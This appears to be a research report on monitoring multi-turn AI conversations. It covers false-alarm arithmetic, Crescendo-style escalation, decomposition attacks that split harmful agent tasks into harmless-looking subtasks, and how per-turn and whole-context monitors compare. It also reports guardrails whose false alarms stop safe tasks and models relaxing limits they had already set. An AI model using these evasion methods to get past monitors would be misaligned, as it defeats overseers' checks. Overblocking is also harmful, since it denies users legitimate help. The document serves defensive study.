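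Automatic blocking requires no review, but its false alarms can stop agents from completing safe tasks for users. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) measured this effect for agents that control a robot body. One agent completed 61.9% of a set of safe tasks without a guardrail, 59.2% with a guardrail that raised false alarms 2.7% of the time, and 45.2% with one that raised them 26.8% of the time. Checks on the agent's detailed plans raised more false alarms than checks on what it perceived, probably because action verbs look riskier out of context. The slowest guardrails had latency ratios of 4.7, 15 and 20.4.

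### How false alarms build up

Every additional check is another chance to flag a harmless user. If a monitor is wrong with probability $p$ at each check and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in $k$ checks is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

With $p$ at 1%, this gives the 18% calculated earlier for 20 checks. If the monitor checks one turn in five, $k$ falls to 4 and the chance of a false alarm falls to about 4%. With 100 checks, the chance is 63%. A provider that checks every turn would need an error rate of about 0.05% per check to hold false alarms to 1% of 20-turn conversations.

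The same arithmetic applies to different checks on one message. *CivicShield* has seven layers of defence. If any layer could block a question alone, their estimated error rates would add up to a 7.8% chance of a wrongful refusal. The design lowers the estimate to about 2.6%, mainly by letting a flag from a single layer raise a risk score without triggering a refusal. That meets *CivicShield*'s target of under 3%, but if errors were independent from one question to the next, 41% of people who asked 20 questions would still be wrongly refused at least once.

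Real errors are not independent, because a cause such as the nurse's questions about overdoses tends to last more than one turn. A whole-context monitor also rereads any suspicious-looking passage at every later check. Pramod and colleagues saw an extreme case in their prompt-injection test, where even the harmless conversations contained a malicious instruction that the agent had ignored. A monitor that scored the conversation's content gave 63% of these harmless conversations its top score. Changing how often the monitor checks them would add or remove few false alarms.

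Suppose, for example, that 5% of harmless conversations are about sensitive subjects, and that the monitor wrongly flags 20% of the turns in those conversations and none in the others. The average error rate is still 1% per turn. If the monitor checks all 20 turns, about 5% of harmless conversations have at least one false alarm, compared with 18% if the errors were spread evenly across conversations. If it checks only four turns, the share is about 3%, compared with 4%. Checking a fifth as many turns therefore reduces the share of conversations with a false alarm by only two-fifths. Nearly all users who discuss sensitive subjects are wrongly flagged at least once when the monitor checks every turn, and well over half are when it checks four.

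Providers therefore need to measure false alarms on whole conversations and can't safely calculate them from a per-turn rate. The result can depend heavily on the threshold. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) used ordinary multi-turn chats to test detectors that track risk across a conversation. One detector, with a threshold chosen on a different dataset, flagged all 120 harmless chats in an early sample. On a larger set of about 1,000 chats, another detector flagged 11.6% or 20%, depending on which version of the same benchmark the researchers used to set its threshold.

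## How do attacks spread across turns get past checks on single messages?

Banks in the United States must report cash deposits of more than $10,000 to the government. A customer who wants to deposit $90,000 without triggering a report might deposit $9,000 a day for ten days. A clerk who takes one of these deposits has no reason to be suspicious, because shops and restaurants often deposit similar sums. The clerk would need to see the account statement to notice the pattern, and more training wouldn't change that.

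A monitor that reads one message at a time sometimes misjudges the text it reads, and a better model might fix that. But the monitor can also judge the text correctly and still miss the attack. A better model won't fix this second problem, because the evidence is in other messages.

### Why a perfect single-message monitor would still fail

Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, as in the earlier base-rate example. An attacker sends twelve messages, each of a kind that is three times as common in harmful conversations as in harmless ones. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then multiplies the odds of harm by three for each message the monitor reads. In general, if $H$ stands for a harmful conversation and $m_1, \dots, m_n$ for its messages,

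$$\frac{P(H \mid m_1,\dots,m_n)}{P(\text{not } H \mid m_1,\dots,m_n)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(m_i \mid H,\, m_1,\dots,m_{i-1})}{P(m_i \mid \text{not } H,\, m_1,\dots,m_{i-1})}$$

Suppose each of twelve messages triples the odds of harm. A monitor that reads only the newest message raises its estimate of the probability of harm from 0.01% to 0.03%, while one that reads all twelve multiplies the odds by 3¹², or about 531,000, and reaches about 98%. This calculation treats the messages as independent evidence. Real messages overlap in what they reveal, so a monitor would usually need more of them to reach 98%.

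Based on one message alone, 0.03% is the correct probability that the message is harmful. If a provider lowered the threshold enough to flag such messages, the monitor would flag about 3,300 harmless ones for every harmful one.

In this example each message carries a little evidence, so a monitor could score messages separately and add up the scores. That won't always work. Ten deposits of $9,000 are suspicious if they all come from one customer but not if they come from ten, and each deposit looks the same in both cases. The formula allows for this because the factor for each message depends on the messages before it. A monitor that never considers a new message together with the earlier ones may find no evidence to add up.

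OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests on a set of difficult conversations about self-harm and violence in which "typically no single message reveals a user's potentially harmful intent", although the wider conversation can make it clear.

### Crescendo and later escalation attacks

Most research on multi-turn attacks measures whether the model complies, and doesn't test whether a monitor would have detected the attack. The results still show how much a provider has to rely on the monitor to catch attacks that the model doesn't refuse.

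Russinovich and colleagues released Crescendo in 2024 and presented it at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, along with a program that runs the attack automatically. They tested the program on part of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. It scored 29–61% higher than earlier jailbreak techniques on OpenAI's GPT-4 and 49–71% higher on Google's Gemini Pro. Both models are now several generations old, so these figures don't show how well the attack works on current models.

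Later work supports the idea that the conversation itself helps the attacker. *MultiBreak* (2026) compared multi-turn attacks with single-message attacks on the same harmful requests. The multi-turn attacks succeeded more often on the first attempt, and their lead grew with the number of turns. Prompts that looked harmless alone became effective as part of a conversation. However, the comparison may overstate the advantage of longer attacks, because *MultiBreak* grouped its prompts by how many turns a successful attack had needed, and a request that took six turns was probably also hard to achieve with a single message.

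More turns also give an attacker more attempts. *MT-JailBench* (2026) points out that one multi-turn method may beat another because it has better prompts, makes better decisions about when to retry or change direction, or has a larger search budget. A per-turn check could flag some of the refused requests that repeated attempts leave behind, but an attacker who needs only harmless-looking prompts leaves no refused requests to flag.

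It is also hard to tell from published success rates whether models are getting better at resisting these attacks. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, does not compare the rates directly because studies use different harmful requests, turn limits, model versions, judges and stopping rules. Success can mean getting one harmful response or completing a whole harmful task, depending on the study.

### What companies report for recent models

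A company's tests of its own models are somewhat easier to compare. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a model released in September, includes tests of both single requests and conversations. For the conversations, Anthropic's policy experts specify a user's character, aims and tactics, and an older Claude model plays that user. The model under test passes only if it behaves appropriately throughout. Anthropic ran these tests without the real-time and offline monitoring it uses in its live service.

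| Subject | Single harmful requests, no standing instructions | Conversations, no standing instructions | Single harmful requests, Claude.ai | Conversations, Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child safety | 99.9% | 84% | 99.98% | 100% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 99.3% | 60% | 100% | 94% |
| Election integrity | 99.7% | 90% | 100% | 88% |

The figures show the percentage of responses that were safe or appropriate. The figures for conversations are less certain, with margins of error of up to 14 percentage points. On Claude.ai, Anthropic's own chat service, the model also receives standing safety instructions.

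Without those instructions, the model did worse in conversations on all three subjects. The model has more chances to fail in a conversation, but that alone can't explain the gap. If it handled every turn of a ten-turn conversation as well as it handled single requests about child safety, it would pass 99% of the conversations. Stricter grading may explain part of the remaining gap, because Anthropic grades each subject's conversations against a separate rubric. The self-harm test also measures care for a vulnerable user more than resistance to an attacker.

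Standing instructions closed most of the gap on child safety and self-harm but had no measurable effect on conversations about elections. Developers who build products on Fable 5.1 have to write such instructions themselves. Without them, the model also did worse than its predecessor in conversations about biological weapons, violent extremism, and tracking and surveillance.

Anthropic's reviewers found that in the longer conversations, the model sometimes helped before it had established what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. Missing information could explain the first problem, since the evidence may not have appeared yet, but not the second, because the model had the whole conversation, including its own earlier refusal. A monitor that reads the whole conversation could make the same mistake.

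Models can reduce the first problem by asking about a user's purpose sooner. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 tended to raise concerns about a request's end goal earlier in conversations than previous models.

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against automated attackers that could probe the model, read its answers and change their strategy over several turns. The model passed only if it withstood every attempt the attacker was allowed. This standard is strict because small chances of failure add up over many attempts, just as false alarms do over many checks. Astra did better than earlier OpenAI models, even though these attackers were quite different from the ones OpenAI had used in training.

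In a separate OpenAI test of attempts to get forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The test wasn't specific to multi-turn attacks, so the results don't show how much of the improvement carries over to gradual escalation.

### Decomposition attacks on agents

*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) notes that better refusals help less against decomposition, because the attacker doesn't need to trick the model into answering any single request.

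In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested whether agents will do a harmful job in pieces after refusing to do it whole. They mention a real espionage campaign, described in a November 2025 Anthropic report, in which the operators divided a cyberattack into subtasks for the company's coding agent, Claude Code. The paper's benchmark, DecompBench, has 253 harmful tasks in a simulated workplace with databases, file storage and a messaging service. Nearly half of the tasks involve financial crime or tampering with audit records. The researchers used a language model to divide the tasks into 1,522 subtasks, an average of six per task.

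Each agent attempted every task both as a single prompt and as a series of subtasks given one at a time. The researchers cleared the conversation history after each subtask to imitate an attacker who uses a different account for every step. Changes to the databases and files carried over from one subtask to the next. A task counted as complete only if every required change was in place at the end.

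To find out whether the subtasks looked harmless, the researchers gave each one to three guard models without the rest of the task. Meta's Llama Guard 4 labelled 97.3% as benign, compared with 97.0% for IBM's Granite Guardian 4.1 and 96.5% for Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. A human annotator checked 150 subtasks and agreed with the guard models on 95% to 99% of them.

These figures also set an upper limit on how many attacks each guard model could have caught. At those rates, each model flagged between about 41 and 53 subtasks. Even if every flag fell in a different task, a model would have flagged something in only 16% to 21% of the tasks, so at least 79% of the attacks would have passed each model without a flag.

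The agents' own refusals fell just as sharply.

| Agent's model | Refused, whole | Refused, split | Completed, whole | Completed, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 14.6% | 0% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7% | 16.6% | 0% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 9.1% | 0% | 64.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 6.2% | 0% | 68.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 88.3% | 5.7% | 0% | 68.3% |
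| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% | 15.7% | 32.0% |

A split task counts as refused if the agent refused any of its subtasks, so the agents had about six chances to refuse each task. They still refused at most one task in six. Because the researchers had cleared the history, each agent in effect checked each turn separately. DecompBench doesn't measure how often the same agents would refuse if they could read the earlier steps.

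Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused the most split tasks and completed fewer than the older models from the same companies. Refusals explain only part of this difference. Ordinary errors, such as malformed commands or values copied wrongly from an earlier step, caused between 68% and 97% of the failures to complete split tasks. Kothamasu and colleagues reviewed the runs and blamed overthinking for the newer models' lower completion rates. Providers can't count on such errors as a safeguard.

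Splitting a task also makes the work easier, so fewer refusals don't fully explain the rise in completed attacks. When the researchers gave the whole tasks to a small Llama model whose safety training had been removed, it refused none of them but completed none. They concluded that an attacker needs a stronger model for these tasks. But they didn't test the small model on the split versions, so such a model might still complete some of the pieces.

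DecompBench probably shows decomposition near its most effective. Kothamasu and colleagues designed its subtasks to look harmless individually, and the guard-model test largely confirms that they do. The benchmark doesn't measure how well real attackers hide their steps, and an attacker who divides a task less carefully gives both the agent and the monitor more to notice. Three models tested on both benchmarks refused between 2% and 6% of the split tasks on DecompBench, compared with between 7% and 24% on MT-AgentRisk, an earlier benchmark that spreads existing harmful tasks over several turns.

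Decomposition was less effective in a test of Fable 5.1 with its safeguards switched on. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs, which spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to reproduce attacks on publicly documented software flaws. The safeguards blocked requests that stated the objective. In ten sessions, the testers got further by splitting the task into defensive or educational requests that Anthropic's policy allows. Six of those sessions produced no working attack, and the other four succeeded only with a less capable model supplying the critical steps.

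Anthropic expects that less capable models could achieve comparable results on their own. If so, the split requests gave the testers little that they couldn't have got elsewhere. This argument would be weaker if the strong model contributed something that weaker models couldn't match.

### Does any single message give the attack away?

Descriptions of these attacks often imply that every message looks innocent. The formal definition requires less. Pramod and colleagues define a decomposition attack as a series of sub-requests $q_1, \dots, q_k$ that together achieve a harmful aim $h$, although none does so alone:

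$$\bigcup_i q_i \models h \quad \text{and} \quad q_i \nvDash h \ \text{ for every } i$$

A request can look suspicious even if it doesn't achieve the harm by itself. For example, asking how to switch off a building's alarm isn't burglary, but a guard would want to know about the question. Which check could catch an attack therefore depends on where in the conversation the evidence appears.

| Where the evidence appears | Check that could in principle see it |
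|---|---|
| The opening message | Per-turn check |
| An explicit request late in the conversation | Per-turn check |
| A late request that makes sense only with earlier turns | Whole-context check |
| The model's answer | Any check that reads answers, including a final-output check |
| One suspicious step among harmless ones | Per-turn check, if it runs at that step |
| The combination of steps in one conversation | Whole-context check |
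| The combination of steps across conversations | A monitor that carries information between conversations |
| An agent's actions or the changes it leaves behind | A check on tool calls or on the finished result |

Some attacks that researchers describe as multi-turn succeed on the first message. *ADVERSA* (2026) ran five conversations with each of three models. Attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in two conversations and Gemini 3.1 Pro in one, each time on the first message. The attacker recovered from a refusal by changing approach in only one of the 15 conversations. That sample is far too small to estimate a rate, but *PsychJail* (2026) found a similar pattern on a larger scale. Its median successful attack on each of four models needed one turn, although its attacker's training rewarded early success. A per-turn check has all the text it needs to catch such attacks, as it does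 when an attacker splits forbidden content within a single prompt.

Escalating attacks often become recognisable near the end. In Anthropic's tests of influence campaigns, simulated users gradually revealed their deceptive purpose. Fable 5.1 helped with the legitimate messaging for one social-media campaign, but declined to produce a coordinated posting schedule and fake account histories that would have made the accounts look independent. A monitor could plausibly recognise a request like that without reading the earlier messages.

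Other final requests can't be understood without the earlier turns. For example, the title of the Crescendo paper is *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, and a check that reads only this message can't tell what "that" refers to. A check on the model's answers could still catch the forbidden text, although Google's output filter missed most of the successful Crescendo attacks.

Some decompositions also contain a step that looks wrong on its own. GPT-5.6 Sol declined at least one subtask in 16.6% of the split DecompBench tasks, although it couldn't read the earlier requests. A per-turn check might catch the same steps. The guard models' 3% flag rate is weaker evidence, because DecompBench has no comparable rate for ordinary office work. If the guard models also flag 3% of harmless database requests, their flags don't help distinguish attacks from ordinary work.

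With agents, evidence can also appear in what the agent does, as it did in the simulated phishing run. DecompBench identifies completed attacks mostly by inspecting the databases and files afterwards, and fixed rules were enough for three-quarters of its checks. In one failed attack, the agent forged a set of records but copied their identification numbers from genuine ones, which an ordinary duplicate check would have caught. Most of the benchmark's checks would be harder for a provider to reproduce, because GPT-4o generated them along with each task, using a plan of the attack that a provider wouldn't have.

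## How much does a monitor gain by reading the whole conversation?

Pramod and colleagues measured what context adds by running monitors that saw different parts of the same conversations. They tested 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 synthetic transcripts of agents at work. In their main test on decomposition attacks, a monitor that read only the agent's current message caught 78% of the harmful conversations, while one that read everything up to that point caught 96%. Both had to keep false alarms to 10% of harmless conversations.

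The harmful tasks came from DecomposedHarm, an earlier collection that splits each task into 3 to 13 harmless-looking requests. It contains only the user's side, so Gemma 4 wrote the agent's replies, its tool calls and simulated results for those calls. This produced 582 harmful conversations and 583 harmless ones. Pramod and colleagues then made a harder version of each harmful conversation by inserting harmless requests from other tasks. A further 1,644 transcripts end with the agent refusing, and 2,828 contain prompt injections.

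### Detection

The table shows four of the monitors, all running on Gemma 4, on the original and harder decomposition attacks together.

| What the monitor reads | What it judges | AUC | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message | The agent's action | 0.904 | 78.4% |
| The whole conversation so far | The overall intent of the tasks | 0.960 | 95.6% |
| The whole conversation so far | The agent's current action | 0.952 | 94.3% |
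| Quotations that another model call selects from the conversation so far | How suspicious the quotations are | 0.953 | 93.2% |

The first and third rows give the fairest comparison because those two monitors judge the same thing at the same points and differ mainly in how much they read. The extra text cut the share of missed attacks from about 22% to 6%. The monitor in the second row missed only 4%, but it also checked more often, after every message from the user, the agent or a tool.

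Context helped every model that ran both the current-message monitor and the intent monitor. On the original attacks, recall rose by 7 percentage points with GPT-5.6 Luna, by 60 with Mistral Small 3.2, and by 13 to 27 with the other seven models. The 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 caught 88% of the attacks when it read the whole conversation, more than the 84% that the 27-billion-parameter version caught from the current message alone.

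The monitor that reads one message at a time has a recall of 78%. It reads what the agent does, and many of these attacks include steps that are harmful in themselves, such as logging in to a company's website with a stolen password. Guard models flagged only about 3% of the subtasks in DecompBench, but they read the user's requests, which the researchers had designed to look harmless.

The transcripts may also have made detection easier for the current-message monitor. Gemma 4 was given the attacker's goal when it wrote the agent's messages, so it could have left clues that a real agent wouldn't. Pramod and colleagues checked for such clues by regenerating 50 harmful conversations without giving Gemma the goal, and detection barely changed. However, they ran this check with the intent monitor, which also reads the user's requests. The current-message monitor relies entirely on the agent's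 messages, so clues would affect its results more. If they did make detection easier, the benchmark understates how much context helps.

The attackers in these transcripts also weren't trying to fool a monitor. In a small follow-up, Gemma 4 reworded conversations that a monitor had caught, with up to five attempts at each. It got 2 of 40 decomposition attacks past the intent monitor and none past the whole-context monitor that judged actions. But Gemma 4 could change only the wording, while a real attacker could also change what the agent does. Pramod and colleagues therefore caution that good results on their benchmark don't show how well a monitor would resist a deliberate attacker.

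Guard models gained less from the full conversation, perhaps because models like Llama Guard 4 are built to judge a single exchange. With its standard policy, Llama Guard 4 caught 83% of the original attacks when it read the whole conversation so far, about the same as Gemma 4 reading only the current message (81%). A policy written for the benchmark raised Llama Guard 4's rate to 89.5%.

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, found signs of a benefit across more products. They tested 19 guardrails, mostly open models but also commercial filters from Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI, on more than 100,000 examples based on published safety policies. For writing code and cybersecurity, they compared results on conversations with results on single statements and requests, leaving out five guardrails that performed too poorly to compare. Twelve of the remaining 14 had a higher F1 score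 on conversations about writing code, and 13 did on conversations about cybersecurity. F1, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, was more than 5% higher on average.

This evidence is weaker than the comparison on Gemma 4 because the conversations and the single requests were different examples. The conversations included a model's replies and gradually revealed what the user wanted, so they may have contained more obvious evidence. Kang and colleagues also show that context can't help if a filter doesn't cover the type of harm. Microsoft's filter and both of OpenAI's moderation models caught at most 0.1% of the unsafe examples about writing code.

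### When does the first flag come?

Recall counts a flag anywhere in a harmful conversation as a detection. Pramod and colleagues also measured how often the first flag fell inside the harm window, which runs from the agent's first harmful commitment to the step that carries out the overall goal. The window's median length was 10 messages for decomposition attacks.

Claude Opus 5 marked the start of each window, following instructions to find the first step that was harmful in itself, such as entering an account without permission, and to ignore public research and unsent drafts. This is partly a matter of judgement. GPT-5.6 Sol labelled 40 of the same conversations and chose the same message in 27. Claude found no such step in 105 of the 1,164 harmful conversations, and the timing results exclude those.

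The first column of figures below shows the best result possible with any threshold within the 10% limit. A provider must choose its threshold before it sees the traffic, so the second column uses thresholds the researchers set on a separate sample of harmless conversations. The third uses the same preset thresholds but also counts a flag raised up to four messages before the window opens.

| Monitor | In window, best threshold | In window, preset threshold | Preset, four messages' grace |
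|---|---|---|---|
| Current message, action | 33% | 33% | 48% |
| Whole conversation, intent | 17% | 4% | 21% |
| Whole conversation, action | 43% | 21% | 40% |
| Selected quotations | 50% | 38% | 58% |

With preset thresholds, each monitor raised its first flag after the window closed in at most 2% of harmful conversations. The intent monitor flagged 89% of harmful conversations before the window opened, compared with 74% for the whole-context action monitor and 44% for the current-message monitor.

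The intent monitor scores low partly because of where it checks. It reads each user request before the agent responds, so it often flags the request that leads to the first harmful step. That flag counts as early because the window opens one message later, with the agent's response. When the researchers counted only its scores on the agent's messages, its best result rose from 17% to 41%, close to the 43% for the monitor that judged actions.

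Other early flags came during preparation for the attack. The researchers examined 21 flags that three of the monitors had raised before the window. Eighteen fell on preparatory steps, such as drafting a phishing email or looking for a target's passwords. Two fell on steps that were already harmful, so the label was late. The remaining flag had no basis, because the agent had only read the user's own mailbox.

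Whether an early flag is a problem depends on what the provider does with it. If the provider blocks automatically, a flag on the draft of a phishing email could stop the attack before anyone receives it. Early flags also add no false alarms, because the 10% limit already covers every flag on a harmless conversation. The low timing scores therefore understate how well whole-context monitors work for automatic blocking. Unless the monitor keeps checking after the first flag, the scores are a more serious concern for human review, because a reviewer who sees only a draft and a search for email addresses might reasonably let the user continue.

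### Refusals and strict limits on false alarms

Reading more also led monitors to flag more attacks that the agent was about to refuse. When Pramod and colleagues had the agent refuse at its first harmful step, the current-message monitor on Gemma 4 flagged 28% of the conversations, the whole-context action monitor 47% and the intent monitor 95%. On all nine models that ran both versions of the action monitor, it flagged more of these conversations with the full history than without it.

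Most of these flags came before the refusal, on the same preparatory steps that produced the early flags. The intent monitor also gave the refusals themselves an average score of 9.3 out of 10, while the two monitors that judged actions gave them the lowest possible score. When an agent declines because a series of requests looks like fraud, its refusal describes the fraud, and a monitor that judges the overall intent of the tasks can treat that description as confirmation.

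Most of the main monitors had no working threshold at a 2% limit on false alarms. One reason is that a conversation's final score is the highest it receives at any check, so one misjudged check is enough to put a harmless conversation at the top of the scale.

A coarse scale makes the problem worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave only whole-number scores. When it judged the intent of the whole conversation, a threshold of 9 flagged about 14% of harmless conversations, while a threshold of 10 flagged none but caught only 55% of the attacks. The sample had fewer than 150 harmless conversations, too few to show that the true false-positive rate was below 2%. Finer scores may help, since the guard models' scores were probabilities and few harmless conversations reached the top of that scale.

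### Is the extra reading worth its cost?

In the earlier example of a million 20-turn conversations, a per-turn check cost $1,000 in reading, and a whole-context check at every turn cost $2,200 with caching. Suppose 100 of those conversations are harmful and the whole-context check raises recall from 78% to 94%, as it did on Gemma 4 for the two monitors that judge actions. The extra $1,200 would catch about 16 more attacks, or one for every $75. Real attacks may be harder to detect than the synthetic ones, and under either check, reviewing the false alarms would cost far more than the reading.

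Giving monitors more context was a better use of money than having them reason for longer. Pramod and colleagues tested four monitor prompts with and without step-by-step reasoning. The reasoning greatly increased the number of tokens the monitors wrote.

| Change to the monitor | Change in AUC, Gemma 4 | Change in AUC, Qwen3.6 |
|---|---|---|
| From the current message to the whole conversation | +0.056 | +0.044 |
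| From a short answer to step-by-step reasoning | +0.013 to +0.036 | −0.024 to −0.004 |

A provider can also save money by running a smaller model, but the loss in detection depends on the attack. The 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 had an AUC of 0.94 on decomposition when it judged intent from the whole conversation, compared with 0.96 for the 27-billion-parameter version. On prompt injection, the whole-context action monitor's AUC fell from 0.98 with the larger model to 0.81 with the smaller one.

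### When more context makes a monitor worse

On prompt injection, the current-message monitor had an AUC of 0.92 on Gemma 4, while the whole-context intent monitor performed close to chance. Even the harmless conversations in that test contained a malicious instruction, which the intent monitor always saw because it read everything. The current-message monitor saw only whether the agent obeyed the instruction.

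The whole-context monitor that judged the agent's actions caught 99.7% of the injections, while the current-message monitor caught 81.5%, so the text itself wasn't the problem. Context helped here too, provided the monitor used it to interpret the agent's current action. The exception was the smallest model, the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, with which the action monitor caught 59% of injections from the current message but only 46% from the whole conversation. A small model may be less able to pick out the relevant part of a long text.

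*StepShield* found that a moderate amount of context worked best. It tested monitors on coding agents that depart from their assigned task, for example by copying secret data or giving themselves extra permissions, and varied how many earlier steps a monitor based on GPT-4.1 mini could read. Its timing measure is the share of detected cases in which the monitor raises its first flag at the first rogue step or within the next three.

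| Steps the monitor reads | Timely share of detected cases | Recall | Timely share of all rogue runs | Delay per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current step only | 0.52 | 58% | 30% | 0.51 seconds |
| Plus 3 earlier steps | 0.56 | 60% | 34% | 0.62 seconds |
| Plus 5 earlier steps | 0.59 | 62% | 37% | 0.71 seconds |
| Plus all earlier steps | 0.55 | 60% | 33% | 0.85 seconds |

The fourth column is the product of the second and third, because a monitor could otherwise score well on timing by catching only the easiest cases. *StepShield* attributes the drop when the monitor reads the full history to irrelevant early steps that dilute the signal, but it didn't test that explanation directly.

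The gap of 0.04 between five steps and the full history is also small, and it could easily have arisen by chance, since each setting detected roughly 400 rogue runs. The runs had at most 20 steps, so the result is weak evidence about conversations with hundreds. *StepShield* doesn't give the false-positive rate for each setting, so some of the gain from the current step alone to five earlier steps could have come with more false alarms.

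These runs also needed less context to catch than a decomposition attack does. Each run begins with ordinary work and then goes wrong at a single step, which a monitor can often detect from that step and the few before it. In a decomposition attack, the first relevant request may come dozens of messages before the harm. The steps before a rogue action in *StepShield* are harmless by design, so a flag on them is a mistake, whereas an early flag in a decomposition attack often falls on real preparation.

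Dilution is easier to explain for a detector that uses gradients. A gradient shows how training would adjust a model's parameters to make a particular reply more likely. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* adapts a detector called GradSafe, which pairs the user's text with the reply "Sure" and computes the gradient on a small set of parameters. GradSafe then measures how closely the direction of that gradient matches the direction for known unsafe requests. Adding harmless turns pulls the gradient away from that direction.

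The researchers tested this detector on 537 multi-turn jailbreaks written by people and 2,000 harmless conversations from real chat logs. Even in long conversations, it worked best when it scored one user turn at a time and took the highest score, and it became steadily less accurate as each score covered more turns.

But the same detector failed almost completely against automated Crescendo attacks. On the 149 attacks that had succeeded, it had an AUC of 0.50 with one-turn scoring, no better than guessing, and with longer windows it ranked the attacks as less suspicious than ordinary chats. The detector reads only the user's messages, which stay close to ordinary ones in a successful Crescendo attack.

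The best window also depended on the model that supplied the gradients. The main results come from Llama 3.1 8B. On Qwen2.5 7B, the detector performed close to chance overall, and reading the full history worked best. A provider therefore can't assume that a window length chosen for one model will suit another.

Harmless text had much less effect on the language-model monitors that Pramod and colleagues tested. Inserting harmless requests into the decomposition attacks lowered recall by 1 to 5 percentage points. A language model can skip an irrelevant request and connect the ones on either side of it, while a gradient detector combines everything into one measurement. Even so, the monitor that read only selected quotations had the best timing. Its design is based on earlier research, which found that monitors often do better when they are given less information.

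### Which earlier turns carry the evidence?

A monitor that reads everything may need only a few of the turns. To find out which ones, Subramanian, Islam and Khan (2026), in *Beyond Unsafe Detection*, took conversations in which a model had given an unsafe answer, replaced a user turn or part of one with neutral text, and let the model respond again. They counted the text they had removed as strong evidence if the score for unsafe behaviour fell by at least 0.40.

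They found at least one such passage in 632 of 1,217 unsafe conversations. For almost all the others, no single replacement had a large enough effect. The harmful meaning in those conversations may have been spread over several turns, so that replacing one passage left enough to produce the same answer. But some of those conversations may not have been unsafe. When two people reviewed a sample without seeing the labels, both judged the outcome unsafe in 84% of the conversations with strong evidence, but in 42% of those supported only by a language model's judgement.

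Subramanian and colleagues then trained a model to detect unsafe conversations and identify the user turns responsible. The model first encodes each turn separately, and a second stage then interprets each turn in light of the others. Removing the second stage affected the two tasks differently.

| Version | Detection (average precision) | Finding the right turns (F1) | Verdict changes to safe after deleting the top evidence |
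|---|---|---|---|
| With context between turns | 94.5% | 61.9% | 48.4% |
| Without context between turns | 97.5% | 50.6% | 17.0% |

Average precision measures how well the model ranks unsafe conversations above safe ones. Without context between turns, the model was slightly better at detection but much worse at finding the text that mattered. For the last column, the researchers deleted the highest-ranked 15% of the user's words and checked whether the model's verdict changed.

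The detection result doesn't mean that reading one turn is enough, because both versions read every turn and combined the results. The conversations also included the assistant's unsafe answers, and an explicit harmful answer can reveal an attack without the earlier turns. A monitor that has to act before the model answers doesn't have that evidence.

Finding the turns responsible for an unsafe answer is useful in itself because it shows a human reviewer where to look. General-purpose language models did this poorly. The model that had given the unsafe answer had an F1 of 36%, and a separate safety judge scored 40%. Both also flagged turns in more than 90% of conversations where no turn was responsible. The specialised model scored 64% but still flagged turns in 29% of those conversations, so a reviewer couldn't treat its flags as proof.

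The highlighted text affected what the assistant wrote. When the researchers deleted it and replayed the conversations, 84% of the final answers that had been unsafe became safe. Two judges agreed on that percentage, though one considered 99 of the original answers unsafe and the other 51.

Existing guard models can miss multi-turn attacks even when they have the full conversation. Subramanian and colleagues ran two of them on 8,057 conversations labeled harmful in another dataset. Llama Guard 3 flagged 11.5% as unsafe and Google's ShieldGemma flagged 12.8%, and only 255 conversations were flagged by both.

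### Conversation length can give away the answer

A monitor can look accurate simply because the harmful conversations in a test are longer. Suppose it gives every turn a random score and rates each conversation by its highest one. If harmful conversations have ten turns and harmless ones have two, the highest of the twelve scores will come from the harmful conversation ten times out of twelve. The monitor would have an AUC of 0.83 without reading a word. In general, with $n$ turns in each harmful conversation and $m$ in each harmless one, random scores give

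$$\text{AUC} = \frac{n}{n+m}$$

This problem affected an early test of the gradient detector. The first harmless conversations in the test were 183 chats that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote on subjects such as cooking and travel, most only two turns long. The detector's AUC was 0.98 against these chats, but fell to 0.76 against the real chats, which were chosen to match the attacks in length. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* attributes the inflated result to both the short length and the unusually clean content of the synthetic chats, but doesn't separate the two effects.

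The inflated test would also have misled a provider about false alarms. A threshold set on the synthetic chats flagged more than 90% of the real harmless chats. Real users have longer conversations and raise more sensitive subjects, and both give a monitor more chances to reach its threshold.

Length probably had little effect on the main decomposition results. In the benchmark that Pramod and colleagues built, the original harmful conversations averaged 30.4 messages and the harmless ones 27.6, so random scores would give an AUC of only about 0.52. The harder attacks averaged 42.1 messages because the researchers inserted requests into them but not into the harmless conversations, and random scores would give an AUC of about 0.60 for them. The extra length gave monitors more chances to flag an attack, which may have hidden some of the damage from dilution.

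Researchers can reduce the problem by matching the lengths of harmful and harmless conversations, as Subramanian and colleagues did for much of their data. They can also rank the test conversations by length alone and report the AUC. If that AUC is well above 0.5, some of the monitor's apparent accuracy may come from length.

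## What is missed when only some turns or only final outputs are checked?

Nearly all the monitors in these tests ran at every turn. When they skipped anything, they skipped a particular kind of message, such as the user's requests. No published experiment seems to vary the share of turns that a chat monitor checks, so estimates of what sampling misses have to come from simple models. The effect of sampling would be easy to test, because Pramod and colleagues stored the score from every check their monitors made and plan to release the scores. A researcher could delete four scores in five and see which attacks the monitors would still have caught.

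### Sampled checks that read one turn

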